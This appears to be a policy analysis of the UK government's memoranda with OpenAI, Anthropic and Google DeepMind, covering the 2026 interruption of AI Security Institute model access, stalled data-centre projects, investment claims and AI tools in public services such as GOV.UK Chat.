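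Ministers' restraint was sensible if they thought they could get the access back quietly. They could not easily criticise Anthropic for following its own government's wishes, and a public row might have hardened the White House's position. But it meant Parliament and the public learned about the interruption from newspapers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, said that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

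The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and AISI would normally have had the model before its release. The reports also don't say when AISI's testers next got a new model, which could have been after the policy changed.

It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. The explanation flatters the British government and may have come from British officials. US policy was changing at the same time. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, an unusual step for an administration that had resisted binding safety rules. American agencies may also have finished examining the September models, which would have given them less reason to keep AISI waiting. If Washington wanted a softer British line on regulation in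 return for access, it did not obviously get one. The Telegraph also reported that Narayan would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the next day, tightening the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches.

By December the government's position was that access was back to normal. Chris Elmore told MPs on 3 December that AISI "continues to test" the most capable models before deployment. He did not mention the interruption, name any model or say whether AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1 (Reed and Elmore). His answer is good evidence that pre-release testing had resumed, but it does not establish that every American developer was providing every important model.

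### Did any company break its memorandum?

Anthropic's one firm promise was to continue its research collaboration with AISI. Withholding one model did not end that collaboration, and Anthropic was still working with AISI on the July incident. But both sides knew in February 2025 that the collaboration already included tests before release, so withholding the model arguably went against the spirit of the document. Withholding every model for a year would arguably have broken its wording too.

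OpenAI's memorandum contains no firm commitments, so the company could hardly have broken it by giving AISI no new models for a few weeks.

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum might have covered the case, since in it the company undertakes to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It is unclear whether the request reached Google. The September reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the models that AISI reportedly missed was Google's. But Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again. Reuters' summary of the same story does not mention Google DeepMind, and Butcher may simply have listed AISI's main partners. However, the senior official's reason for the policy was that the developers were "American companies", and the party to Google DeepMind's memorandum is Google LLC of California.

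If Google did withhold a model, it might still have kept even its stronger promise, because AISI could have received the model after the US government but before any other outside tester.

The companies may have departed from their separate access agreements with AISI, which are not public and presumably cover timing in more detail than the memoranda do. Those agreements might also include an exception for a company that withholds a model at its own government's request, which an American developer's lawyers would naturally ask for.

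Of the promises involved, the US government's own fits worst with these events. In their 2025 technology memorandum, the UK and the US agreed to advance the partnership between AISI and CAISI. Asking companies to withhold models from AISI seems hard to reconcile with that commitment, although a request that AISI wait is not quite a refusal to cooperate.

### Access by permission from Washington

One reading of the episode is that AISI gets access to American models only while the US government allows it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank generally friendly to AISI, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". The Next Web quotes him as saying that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign institutes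 with early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad.

The way the interruption happened supports him. In September the White House asked the companies to withhold their models and, as far as the reports show, did not use a law to compel them. At least one seems to have complied. Anthropic had particular reason to avoid another fight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, the first such designation for an American firm, and that the two were still in a legal battle. After that and the June export order, a memorandum with DSIT was unlikely to outweigh a request from the White House.

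The reversal was another decision made in Washington, so it does not really count against this reading. Before the interruption, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had written that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to advanced AI. AISI regained access in October, but the terms are still not public.

### The case for good relations

The other reading is more favourable to the voluntary system. AISI had kept its access through the much harsher restrictions of June and July, lost it for some weeks, and then got it back without a public quarrel. The institute is useful to the developers and has hired some of their staff, which helped build trust, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.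 If he is right about that, American officials also lose something when AISI cannot test a model.

Defenders of this view add that a British statute would not have helped. They are right on this narrow point, because Parliament cannot make an American company disobey the American government, and an export-control order would have been legally binding on the company. Europe's experience also supports them. The EU has strong AI laws, but its cyber-security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and still did not have the newest model, Mythos 5.1. The comparison is rough, because ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI Act.

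Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite lesson. He said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A rule requiring testing before sale could have had some effect here, because Fable 5.1 was available to British customers from its first day. Anthropic would have had to delay its British launch or ask the US government for an exception, and the government might still have refused.

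McBride's reading better explains who controls access, but the more favourable reading is right that the UK government can sometimes persuade the US government to restore it. The UK succeeded when the US request was a few weeks old and came from an administration that changed its mind about AI several times that year. It might not succeed against a settled policy or a formal export ban.

This case shows that the US government can interrupt AISI's access. A single case is not enough to predict how often that will happen or how long the next interruption will last. It also doesn't show that good relations with the companies, rather than relations between the two governments, restored access. The companies probably had little say by then.

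The memoranda seem to have played almost no part. Both companies that the White House reportedly approached had signed one, so having a memorandum did not protect access, and neither Reuters' nor Butcher's account of the reversal mentions one. Ministers may have cited the memoranda privately, but the documents did not include the promise ministers most needed, that AISI would see each new model before its release.

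## What became of the data centre and laboratory plans

The plans for data centres and laboratories are easier to check than the security work, because outsiders can see construction. OpenAI's memorandum with DSIT raised only the possibility of OpenAI taking part in AI Growth Zones, where developers get better access to power and help with planning, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025). Eight weeks later OpenAI announced a much more specific plan, which it paused within seven months.

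### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, the week of Donald Trump's state visit, with two partners. NVIDIA would provide the chips, and Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres, would house them. The aim was to run OpenAI's models on computers in the UK for customers such as public services, banks and national security bodies, which may need their data to stay under British law.

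OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, in the first quarter of 2026. The number could rise to 31,000 over time. Offtake means agreeing to take what a supplier produces, so OpenAI was committing only to consider renting capacity from Nscale. It gave no sum of money and named only one site, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that is part of a new AI Growth Zone.

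Some press coverage left out the qualifications. Nine days later, UKTN's *Government backs North East AI Growth Zone* (2025) reported that phase one would put up to 8,000 GPUs in place early the next year, without mentioning that this was exploratory. Bdaily's *North East to 'ignite new industrial revolution'* (2025) even reported that Nscale would make the chips at Cobalt Park.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which the first chips might have arrived. It told reporters that it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and would go ahead once regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the company gave no date for resuming. Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone ahead with leasing the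 chips.

OpenAI does not appear to have restarted the project since. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, wrote in late October that companies had abandoned investment pledges from the previous autumn. "Abandoned" is harsher than "paused", but the project has no restart date and no chips, so the pause is hard to tell apart from a cancellation.

It is unclear whether the memorandum led to Stargate UK. OpenAI wrote that the project "follows" the memorandum, and the two are close in time and subject. But OpenAI also called Stargate UK part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for selling such arrangements to governments generally. Microsoft, which had no memorandum with DSIT, announced a firmer deal with Nscale on the same day as Stargate UK. The memorandum may well have got the right people talking, but companies evidently didn't need one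 to make plans to build in Britain that September.

OpenAI also fulfilled its infrastructure clause by exploring whether to take part in an AI Growth Zone. It decided not to for the time being.

### Electricity, copyright and a share sale

Nscale's other big British project also ran into trouble, which makes the complaint about power more believable. Nscale (2025) had announced up to 58,640 GPUs for the UK: the full 31,000 for Stargate UK, 23,040 for a site at Loughton in Essex that Microsoft would use, and 4,600 for a cloud service run with NVIDIA. More than half of the total therefore depended on OpenAI choosing to expand a project it had only agreed to explore.

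The plans for Loughton were firmer. Nscale said that Microsoft had "entered a commitment", gave a delivery date of early 2027 and said the site would house the UK's largest AI supercomputer. In September 2026, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that there might not be enough power for it until the next decade. Microsoft pulled out in October. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* described the company as the site's intended anchor tenant, and Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, attributed the decision to worries about power supply. The announced customers for about 92% of Nscale's 58,640 GPUs had therefore paused or left within 13 months, though Nscale could still find others.

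Microsoft's electricity problem was reportedly whether the grid could supply enough power to Loughton, while OpenAI's was the price. British industrial electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced Stargate UK, so high prices cannot alone explain why it changed its mind, though Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that the company was worried about costs rising further.

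OpenAI's complaint about regulation, which was mainly about copyright, is less convincing. The government had planned to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work without permission, but retreated after musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa objected. In late March 2026 it adopted a holding position that kept the restrictions. But OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its models, and copyright law on training matters much less for that. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems and more regulation.

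Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought the stated reasons were real but incomplete. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to cut risky spending. Chips were hard to get, similar American projects had been delayed, and nobody knew how soon AI would earn back the investment. McCluggage also suspected that OpenAI was using the pause to press ministers for clearer support. Bloomberg also linked the pause to spending restraint before the share sale. Spending restraint seems the best explanation because it accounts for the timing, which electricity prices and copyright don't explain very well. OpenAI's statement proves that it had paused the project but is much weaker evidence of why, since a company about to sell shares would prefer to attribute a pause to British electricity prices than to its own budget.

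Ministers had named power and planning as the main obstacles from the start, and they designed the growth zones to remove them. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, thought the government had added another obstacle by "ducking" the copyright question, and he wanted an AI bill to settle it.

### What the planning records show

Computer Weekly checked Cobalt Park at the time of the pause and found no planning applications for data centre capacity and no construction under way. The first phase of 8,000 GPUs may not have needed either, because Nscale might have fitted them into existing buildings if there was room. Loughton's design put 23,040 GPUs in 50 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 megawatts, and Cobalt Park already had about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity. All 31,000 would have needed about 67 megawatts, nearly twice what the park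 had, although Nscale expected to use several sites. The lack of applications is therefore better evidence that nobody had started on the expansion than that nobody had started on the first phase.

The growth zones as a whole have a mixed record. The property data firm Search Acumen counted relevant planning permissions through freedom of information requests, and Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported the results in August 2026. South Oxfordshire, which contains Culham, the first zone, granted one permission in 2025, after five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four. But many of the North Tyneside projects were already in the planning system when the government created the zone there in September 2025, so the zone did not prompt those applications.

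Culham is more awkward for ministers, who cannot easily blame a shortage of power. The government chose the site partly because a large fusion experiment had closed and freed up its grid connection.

Planning records are useful because councils produce them and developers have to pay to appear in them. But they omit the designs and grid applications that a developer may spend a year on before seeking permission, and they don't show whether an approved project will be built. Andrew Lloyd, managing director of Search Acumen, suggested that developers were waiting until they were surer of grid connections, policy and customers. He also wanted a standard public dataset of projects in each zone, which would be an easy improvement.

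Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, agreed to install equipment at a data centre campus in Newport. This was the first announced commercial commitment of capacity in the South Wales zone. Nebius has no memorandum with DSIT.

### The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal

Two days after the Stargate UK announcement, the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers. It is a memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two sides "intend to collaborate closely" on AI infrastructure and plan to promote exports of each other's chips, data centres and models.

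Like the company memoranda, the technology deal between the UK and the US creates no legal obligations, and the text published by the White House commits neither government to spend anything. Unusually, the deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, so the US could hold up cooperation on AI because of a trade dispute. Once the deal takes effect, a ministerial working group would meet within six months.

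Kirkwood writes that the deal fell through almost immediately because the two governments disagreed about American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, but the two sides remained deadlocked on online safety and tax. The tax is a 2% levy on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and it falls mostly on American firms. In August Andy Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, though it reportedly sought a global replacement rather than simple abolition. Kirkwood described the revival in late October as partial, and worried that Britain would give up its power to regulate technology companies in return for a deal of doubtful value.

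Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others pledged a combined £31 billion of private investment alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. The text of the deal does not include any of that money, so the stalled talks did not cancel any of it. OpenAI and Microsoft did change their plans, but neither gave the talks as a reason.

Pia Hüsch, an analyst at the defence think tank RUSI, argued in *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments* that Britain could not meet its AI ambitions without American money, and that this dependence contradicted its wish for sovereign technology. Her objection applies even if the companies keep their pledges. Stargate UK was meant to provide sovereign computing, but a company in San Francisco was able to stop it on its own.

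### The £30 billion for the North East

The government and its partners used several large investment figures within a few months, and people can easily confuse them.

| Figure | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| £31 billion | Technology companies' pledges beside the UK-US deal | September 2025 |
| Up to £30 billion | Possible private investment in the North East AI Growth Zone | September 2025 |
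| More than £24.25 billion | Private commitments to UK technology that the government partly credited to the UK-US deal | November 2025 |
| £28.2 billion | Prospective investment in all five AI Growth Zones | By January 2026 |

The figures partly overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The £30 billion figure is the most closely related to OpenAI's memorandum, because Cobalt Park is in the North East zone. In the UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, ministers said the zone was "set to" attract up to that amount and create more than 5,000 jobs, but gave no date.

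Only a third of the £30 billion had a named investor. Funds run by Blackstone, an American investment firm, were to put £10 billion into a data centre campus at Cambois, near Blyth. The North East Combined Authority, the regional body led by the elected mayor, described the other £20 billion as potential investment from future partners. It listed Stargate UK separately.

Blackstone's £10 billion wasn't new either. Bdaily called it "previously-announced", and the government had welcomed it in September 2024, before any company memorandum existed. Blackstone's European chairman, quoted in Infrastructure Intelligence's *North-east AI Growth Zone to bring £30bn investment and 5,000 jobs*, described it as "projected investment", which is weaker than a commitment. The amount Blackstone has spent doesn't seem to be public. But its data centre company, QTS, was building at Cambois by early 2026,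 with an opening due in 2028, so at least this part of the figure has led to construction.

The jobs figure also had a weak basis, according to the campaign group Foxglove (2026). Ministers had claimed 4,000 jobs for Cambois. When Chi Onwurah asked where the number came from, they cited Northumberland County Council. Foxglove then sent the council a freedom of information request and worked with the Financial Times on an analysis that, in Foxglove's words, exposed "shoddy working".

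OpenAI's pause did not reduce the £30 billion figure, because Stargate UK was never part of it. The combined authority's draft *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026) still used the figure a month later. The government's total for all five zones looks more careful. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* gives it as £28.2 billion by January 2026, which is less than ministers had claimed for the North East alone four months earlier. Officials must have left out much of the money that had no investor.

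No company memorandum caused the £30 billion. Blackstone never signed one and made its plan before the memoranda, and the rest of the money had no investor behind it. Google also announced its £5 billion for British AI infrastructure and research before Trump's visit, and Google DeepMind signed its memorandum three months later. The UK government included the £5 billion in its press release about the memorandum, where a quick reader could mistake it for a result of the agreement.

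In the same press release, the government said the UK-US deal had "helped secure" £24.25 billion in November alone, which it converted into £816 million a day, or £516,000 a minute. (£816 million a day is about £567,000 a minute.) "Helped secure" could mean anything from playing a decisive role to providing well-timed publicity, and such announcements can establish only that a company was willing to be associated with a number on a particular day.

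### Google DeepMind's automated laboratory

Google DeepMind's planned laboratory is a smaller promise with a clearer deadline, as it is due to open in 2026. It is meant mainly for finding new superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity with no resistance. Known superconductors work only when very cold or under enormous pressure, which is a large part of why hospital MRI scanners cost so much. Scientists have spent decades looking for one that works in ordinary conditions, which would be extremely valuable.

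Gemini is to act as what Kahn called the laboratory's scientific brain, while robots make and measure hundreds of materials a day. Presumably the model will propose a material, the robots will try to make and test it, and the model will use the results to choose the next one. Chemists working by hand are far slower, so the robots could save years if the model's suggestions are good.

The laboratory was promised for 2026, so in early December the company still had a few weeks to open it. The government's press release gave no address, budget or number of staff, so even a very small facility with a few robots could count as opening on time. Better evidence that the laboratory works would be a new material that other laboratories can make from the published instructions and confirm has the claimed properties.

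The memorandum does not mention this laboratory and probably had little to do with the plan either. The company already has its headquarters and many of its scientists in London, so it had good reasons to build there anyway. The government could still help with things such as a site, permits or visas for researchers.

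## What reached public services, and how it was bought

The use of AI in public services is less visible to outsiders than a building site, but officials have to document more of it. Departments answer freedom of information requests and MPs' questions, and publish notices for most of what they pay for.

### The Valliance request

In early 2026 the consultancy Valliance asked DSIT, under the Freedom of Information Act, what had resulted from the OpenAI memorandum. Seven months after the signing, DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*.

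The meaning of DSIT's reply depends heavily on Valliance's questions, which the press paraphrased. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, wrote that Valliance asked which problems the government was prioritising, how many projects had moved past the experimental stage, and when the public would benefit. The sentence quoted from DSIT's reply doesn't address priorities or timing. It only implies that no projects had moved past the experimental stage, because no trials had been held.

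The reply is also limited to DSIT and to trials under the memorandum. The memorandum leaves purchases to separate agreements, so a department that bought ChatGPT would not count. Research with AISI and staff use of a finished product would not count either, because they are not trials. DSIT's answer could therefore be true even though some civil servants elsewhere in Whitehall used OpenAI's tools every day.

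The answer is still embarrassing for DSIT, because it had signed the memorandum itself and seven months is plenty of time for a small trial. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which was part of DSIT, ran one of its own AI pilots in four weeks.

Valliance has a commercial interest in the story. It calls itself an "AI-native" consultancy, and its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, told reporters that Britain had plenty of ambition and spending but that "the issue is in delivery", a problem that companies hire consultancies to solve. This doesn't make the reply less reliable, because DSIT wrote it. But Valliance chose what to ask, and a question about OpenAI's products across the whole government would have made a less striking story.

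Neither UKTN nor Lagonsin published a response from OpenAI. The government came closest to offering a defence in Parliament, a few days before Lagonsin's article.

### What ministers told MPs in March 2026

In his March answer about measurable deliverables, republished by Parallel Parliament, Narayan gave two examples from public services. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". He gave no example of Google DeepMind's work in public services. He gave no date, cost, number of users or target for either example, and did not say whether the memoranda had led to them.

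Another question was about the Anthropic pilot's effect on user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, answered on 16 March that the pilot "will be concluding soon" and that the final report would consider accuracy and value. He did not mention call centres, where any savings would be easiest to count.

The MP who asked how many memoranda were with British companies had also asked about DSIT's service agreements for AI and about fair access to government contracts. Narayan gave no figure for the service agreements. On access, he said DSIT had an AI Commercial Strategy meant to help officials choose the best way to buy and to support small British firms. He didn't say how many contracts such firms had won.

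The products behind these answers are easy to mix up, because two of them are on GOV.UK and use Claude.

| | Price | Competition | Start | Published evaluation | Latest official position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat (Claude) | None in DSIT's record | GDS compared several companies' models | Development in 2023; in the app from March 2026 | Yes, by GDS itself | Experimental (August 2026) |
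| GOV.UK jobseeker assistant (Claude) | £0 | Open, below the legal threshold | Planned for October 2025; supplier announced January 2026 | None known | Pilot "concluding soon" (March 2026) |
| ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | October 2025 | A general claim that staff saved time | Work with OpenAI continuing (March 2026) |
| Gemini for Government | No known purchase | None known | None known | None known | Something to explore, under the memorandum |

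### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses the government's published guidance to answer questions on topics such as tax, benefits and driving. DSIT explained how it works in a transparency record in October 2025. GDS first filters out pages that may contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 of roughly 700,000. It splits those into short passages and stores each as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to Claude, which uses them to write an answer. A language model then checks the answer for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice, and the user sees it with links to the original pages.

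Unlike most projects connected with the memoranda, this tool has a published evaluation. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers a web pilot with 10,136 users and an app pilot with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the failures answered only part of the question. The tool answered 88% of questions within its scope, took 10.7 seconds on average, and resisted all 508 attempts to trick it into a harmful or inappropriate reply.

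The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reported that 73% of app users surveyed found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but its list of methods shows only 45 survey responses in the app study. The percentages match 33 and 29 of those responses. With so few, true satisfaction among the pilot's users could easily be anywhere from half to three-quarters, even if the respondents were typical.

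GDS opened the tool to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without advertising it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, or about 300 a day, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000, so about 1.4% of them had tried the tool. He also reported that DSIT hoped to relieve call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them about things the tool could answer. Use had probably grown since the launch, but 300 questions a day would have made no noticeable difference to the call centres. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "an experimental AI tool".

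How the government obtained Anthropic's help is less clear. DSIT had to state the procurement procedure in the transparency record, and it wrote "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". That is not a procedure in the Procurement Act, and DSIT did not explain it. The record lists Anthropic's role as general advice and engineering support, so the phrase may refer to an unpaid arrangement. The model runs on Bedrock, an Amazon service that rents access to AI models, so presumably the government pays Amazon for each use and Amazon pays Anthropic. In that case there might be no contract with Anthropic to publish, although Anthropic would still earn money from GOV.UK.

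In October 2025 a peer asked how the government had assessed Anthropic's use of copyrighted books and other works before "awarding the contract" for the chat service. Lloyd of Effra (2025) replied in *Electronic Government* that civil servants were building the service entirely in-house and chose models for performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards. She neither confirmed nor denied that there was a contract.

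The tool did not come from a memorandum. GDS began work on it in 2023, first using OpenAI's technology. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, said that his team tested several models, including open-source ones, and picked the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. That is enough to explain the choice of Claude, though Anthropic's memorandum could have played a part, since by October 2025 GDS was using a Claude model released three months after Kyle and Amodei signed. OpenAI's memorandum, signed in July 2025, did not bring GDS back to OpenAI's models. The free engineering advice is the part most likely to have depended on Anthropic's memorandum.

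### The jobseeker assistant

The second product is easier to attribute to the memorandum. Anthropic called it "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. It is an "agent", meaning it is supposed to take people through a process as well as answer questions. It would give career advice, point people to training and the right services, and remember earlier conversations.

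DSIT ran a competition for the project. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Anthropic memorandum, it published *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice inviting companies to discuss the project. The notice set out three phases. In the "Scan" phase, which was over or nearly over, officials had learned about AI agents through "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". A pilot would follow in 2025/26 and a national service in 2026/27. DSIT wanted companies developing their own large language models. It told AI consultancies, integrators and several other kinds of firm that the early tenders were not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. Interested companies were given six days' notice of a half-hour webinar.

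DSIT published the tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August, with bids due by noon on 12 September. The contract had an estimated value of £0 and was to run for a year from October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT would judge bids on technical quality. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, told its members in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the winner would work unpaid for 12 months with a "clear pathway to production deployment". It acknowledged that working unpaid would limit who could take part, and said smaller firms could expect paid contracts later.

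The competition was legally open, but few companies could realistically win it. A bidder needed advanced models of its own and enough money to lend engineers to the government for a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had both, but most British AI firms didn't.

DSIT announced Anthropic as the winner on 27 January 2026. By March, DSIT's official procurement record still contained only the two notices, with no award, no list of bidders and no scores. That was probably lawful, because departments have to publish details of these smaller contracts only if they are worth £12,000 or more, and this one was priced at zero.

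The project still cost public money. DSIT paid Mthree, a technology staffing and training company, £99,000 for cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative", which is presumably the same programme (DSIT, 2026). That contract ran from 27 January to 31 March 2026 and, unlike Anthropic's, has a published award notice.

It is unclear how far the assistant has got. In January, DSIT expected pilots to begin later in the year, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). Seven weeks later, Murray said the pilot was about to finish. In March, officials may have used "pilot" to mean building and testing a prototype, with a trial on real jobseekers to come. Mthree's contract ended that month, which fits this reading. No evaluation seems to have appeared since. The original term ended on 1 October 2026, so by December the work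 was either over or in its extension.

It is harder to judge whether the assistant would have existed without the memorandum than it is for GOV.UK Chat. The government wanted AI agents anyway, and an open tender doesn't require a memorandum. But Anthropic and DSIT worked together in the months before the tender, and the stated basis for that work was the memorandum. Judging by the dates, the memorandum probably didn't create the project, but it helped to shape it.

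### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

In October 2025 David Lammy, then the justice secretary, announced that 2,500 civil servants in his ministry would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The ministry had already tried it, and staff reportedly saved time on routine work such as drafting and analysing documents. The announcement didn't include the price or the method of purchase. It also said that OpenAI would let its British business customers store their data in the UK. This may be what Narayan meant when he told MPs that the ministry and OpenAI were supporting businesses, since that description doesn't fit civil servants using a chatbot very well.

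This was the largest known use of OpenAI's products to follow the memorandum, and it began three months after the signing. Justice was one of the fields the memorandum named. But the ministry's own AI plan, published at the end of July 2025, already aimed to give staff AI assistants, and large organisations of every kind were buying such tools that year. The ministry would probably have bought ChatGPT or a rival product without the memorandum. DSIT's reply to Valliance also suggests this, because DSIT had good reason to say so if the government saw the trial as a result of the memorandum.

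A claim that staff saved time is a poor way to evaluate a tool, because officials who try a new one usually report that it saves time. A useful study would check whether they finished more work or made fewer mistakes than colleagues without it.

### Gemini for Government

The Google DeepMind memorandum only commits the two sides to "explore" Gemini for Government, and there is no known British contract, price or start date. Ministers did not mention the product in their March answers. There is no public record of a deployment, though a department could have tried the product since then without announcing it.

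Such an offer might begin as it did in the US, where Google agreed in August 2025 to supply Gemini for Government to federal agencies for 47 cents per agency until the end of 2026. That price can't come close to covering Google's costs. The deal makes sense for Google only if agencies get used to the product and later pay much more, or if having the government as a customer is valuable in itself. A British department that accepted similar terms would save money in the first year, but it should find out before starting what it would pay in the third year.

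### Does a memorandum help a company win work?

The Ada Lovelace Institute has criticised the memoranda over accountability, measurement and lock-in (dependence on one supplier that makes switching costly). The government replies that a memorandum gives a company no advantage in procurement, and DSIT and Google wrote much the same into the Google DeepMind memorandum.

That reply addresses neither accountability nor measurement. The institute is right about measurement, since Narayan could not or would not name a single measurable deliverable. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found a similar weakness across digital government. Its report *Rewiring the state* (2026) said that the government's digital roadmap would have been "significantly improved" by overall measures of delivery.

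Pages on GOV.UK support the government's reply fairly well as a statement about procedure. DSIT ran an open competition for the jobseeker assistant, although it already had a memorandum with Anthropic. Cohere and OpenAI had memoranda too by the time the tender opened, so Anthropic was not the only partner that could have bid. Departments can also buy Claude without a memorandum, because suppliers list it on the government's Digital Marketplace.

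In practice the claim is doubtful. Officials learned what AI agents could do partly from companies that might later bid, then wrote a tender that suited such companies. Anthropic knew the department and its plans from months of joint work, while a rival could have met the same officials at a half-hour webinar. Officials may well have offset this advantage, as the law requires, for instance by sharing what they had learned with every bidder. Outsiders cannot check, because DSIT has not published the number of bids, the scores or the names of the companies in the "Scan" phase. Anthropic could also afford to work unpaid for a year, but that advantage came from its wealth, which it would have had without a memorandum.

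Ordinary purchases are much easier to trace. In October 2025 DSIT signed a one-year contract worth £104,000 before tax for access to AI models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, and published the details two weeks later in *API Access OpenRouter* (DSIT, 2025). A £700,000 contract with the reseller Softcat for AI coding assistants, reported by DSIT (2026), also has a named supplier, a price and an end date. Anyone can compare these figures with the next contract. Anthropic's free work provides no such baseline, so it will be difficult to judge whether a later paid contract is good value.

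The evidence on lock-in is mixed. GDS has already moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, and it built the system so that it can change models again. The jobseeker assistant could be harder to move, because an agent that remembers users and guides them through several services needs extensive retesting with any new model. Anthropic aims for the government to be able to "independently maintain" the assistant. That would make the government less dependent on Anthropic's engineers, but the assistant would still depend on Claude.

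GOV.UK Chat's more serious dependence is on Amazon. It reaches Claude through Amazon's service, keeps users' questions in an Amazon database, and finds relevant guidance with an Amazon search tool and an Amazon model. Replacing all of these would be a much bigger job than replacing Claude. The science committee called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers, and cited Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, none of which has a memorandum with DSIT.

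## What the state and the companies each give and gain

Ministers and companies both call their relationship a partnership, but neither side has published an account of what it contributes. Much of what they contribute has no price, and they exchange most of it outside the memoranda.

| Contribution | Giver | Main cost to the giver | Does it depend on a memorandum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing and advice on safeguards | State | AISI's staff time | No |
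| Protective security advice | State | Little, since much of it is already public | No |
| Public-sector sales | State | The price of the product | No |
| Endorsement | State | Some freedom to criticise | Partly, since signing is itself an endorsement |
| Early access to models | Companies | Engineers' time, possible leaks or delay | No, though Google DeepMind's promises priority |
| Data on how people use AI | Companies | Little | Partly |
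| Engineers on loan | Companies | Salaries | Possibly, for Anthropic's work on GOV.UK |
| Model credits | Companies | Computing power | No |

### What the government can offer

AISI's expertise is the best thing the government has to offer the companies. Computer Weekly reported that Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain had the world's most advanced capabilities for understanding frontier models. She was praising her own department, but developers keep lending AISI their engineers' time, which suggests they find its work useful.

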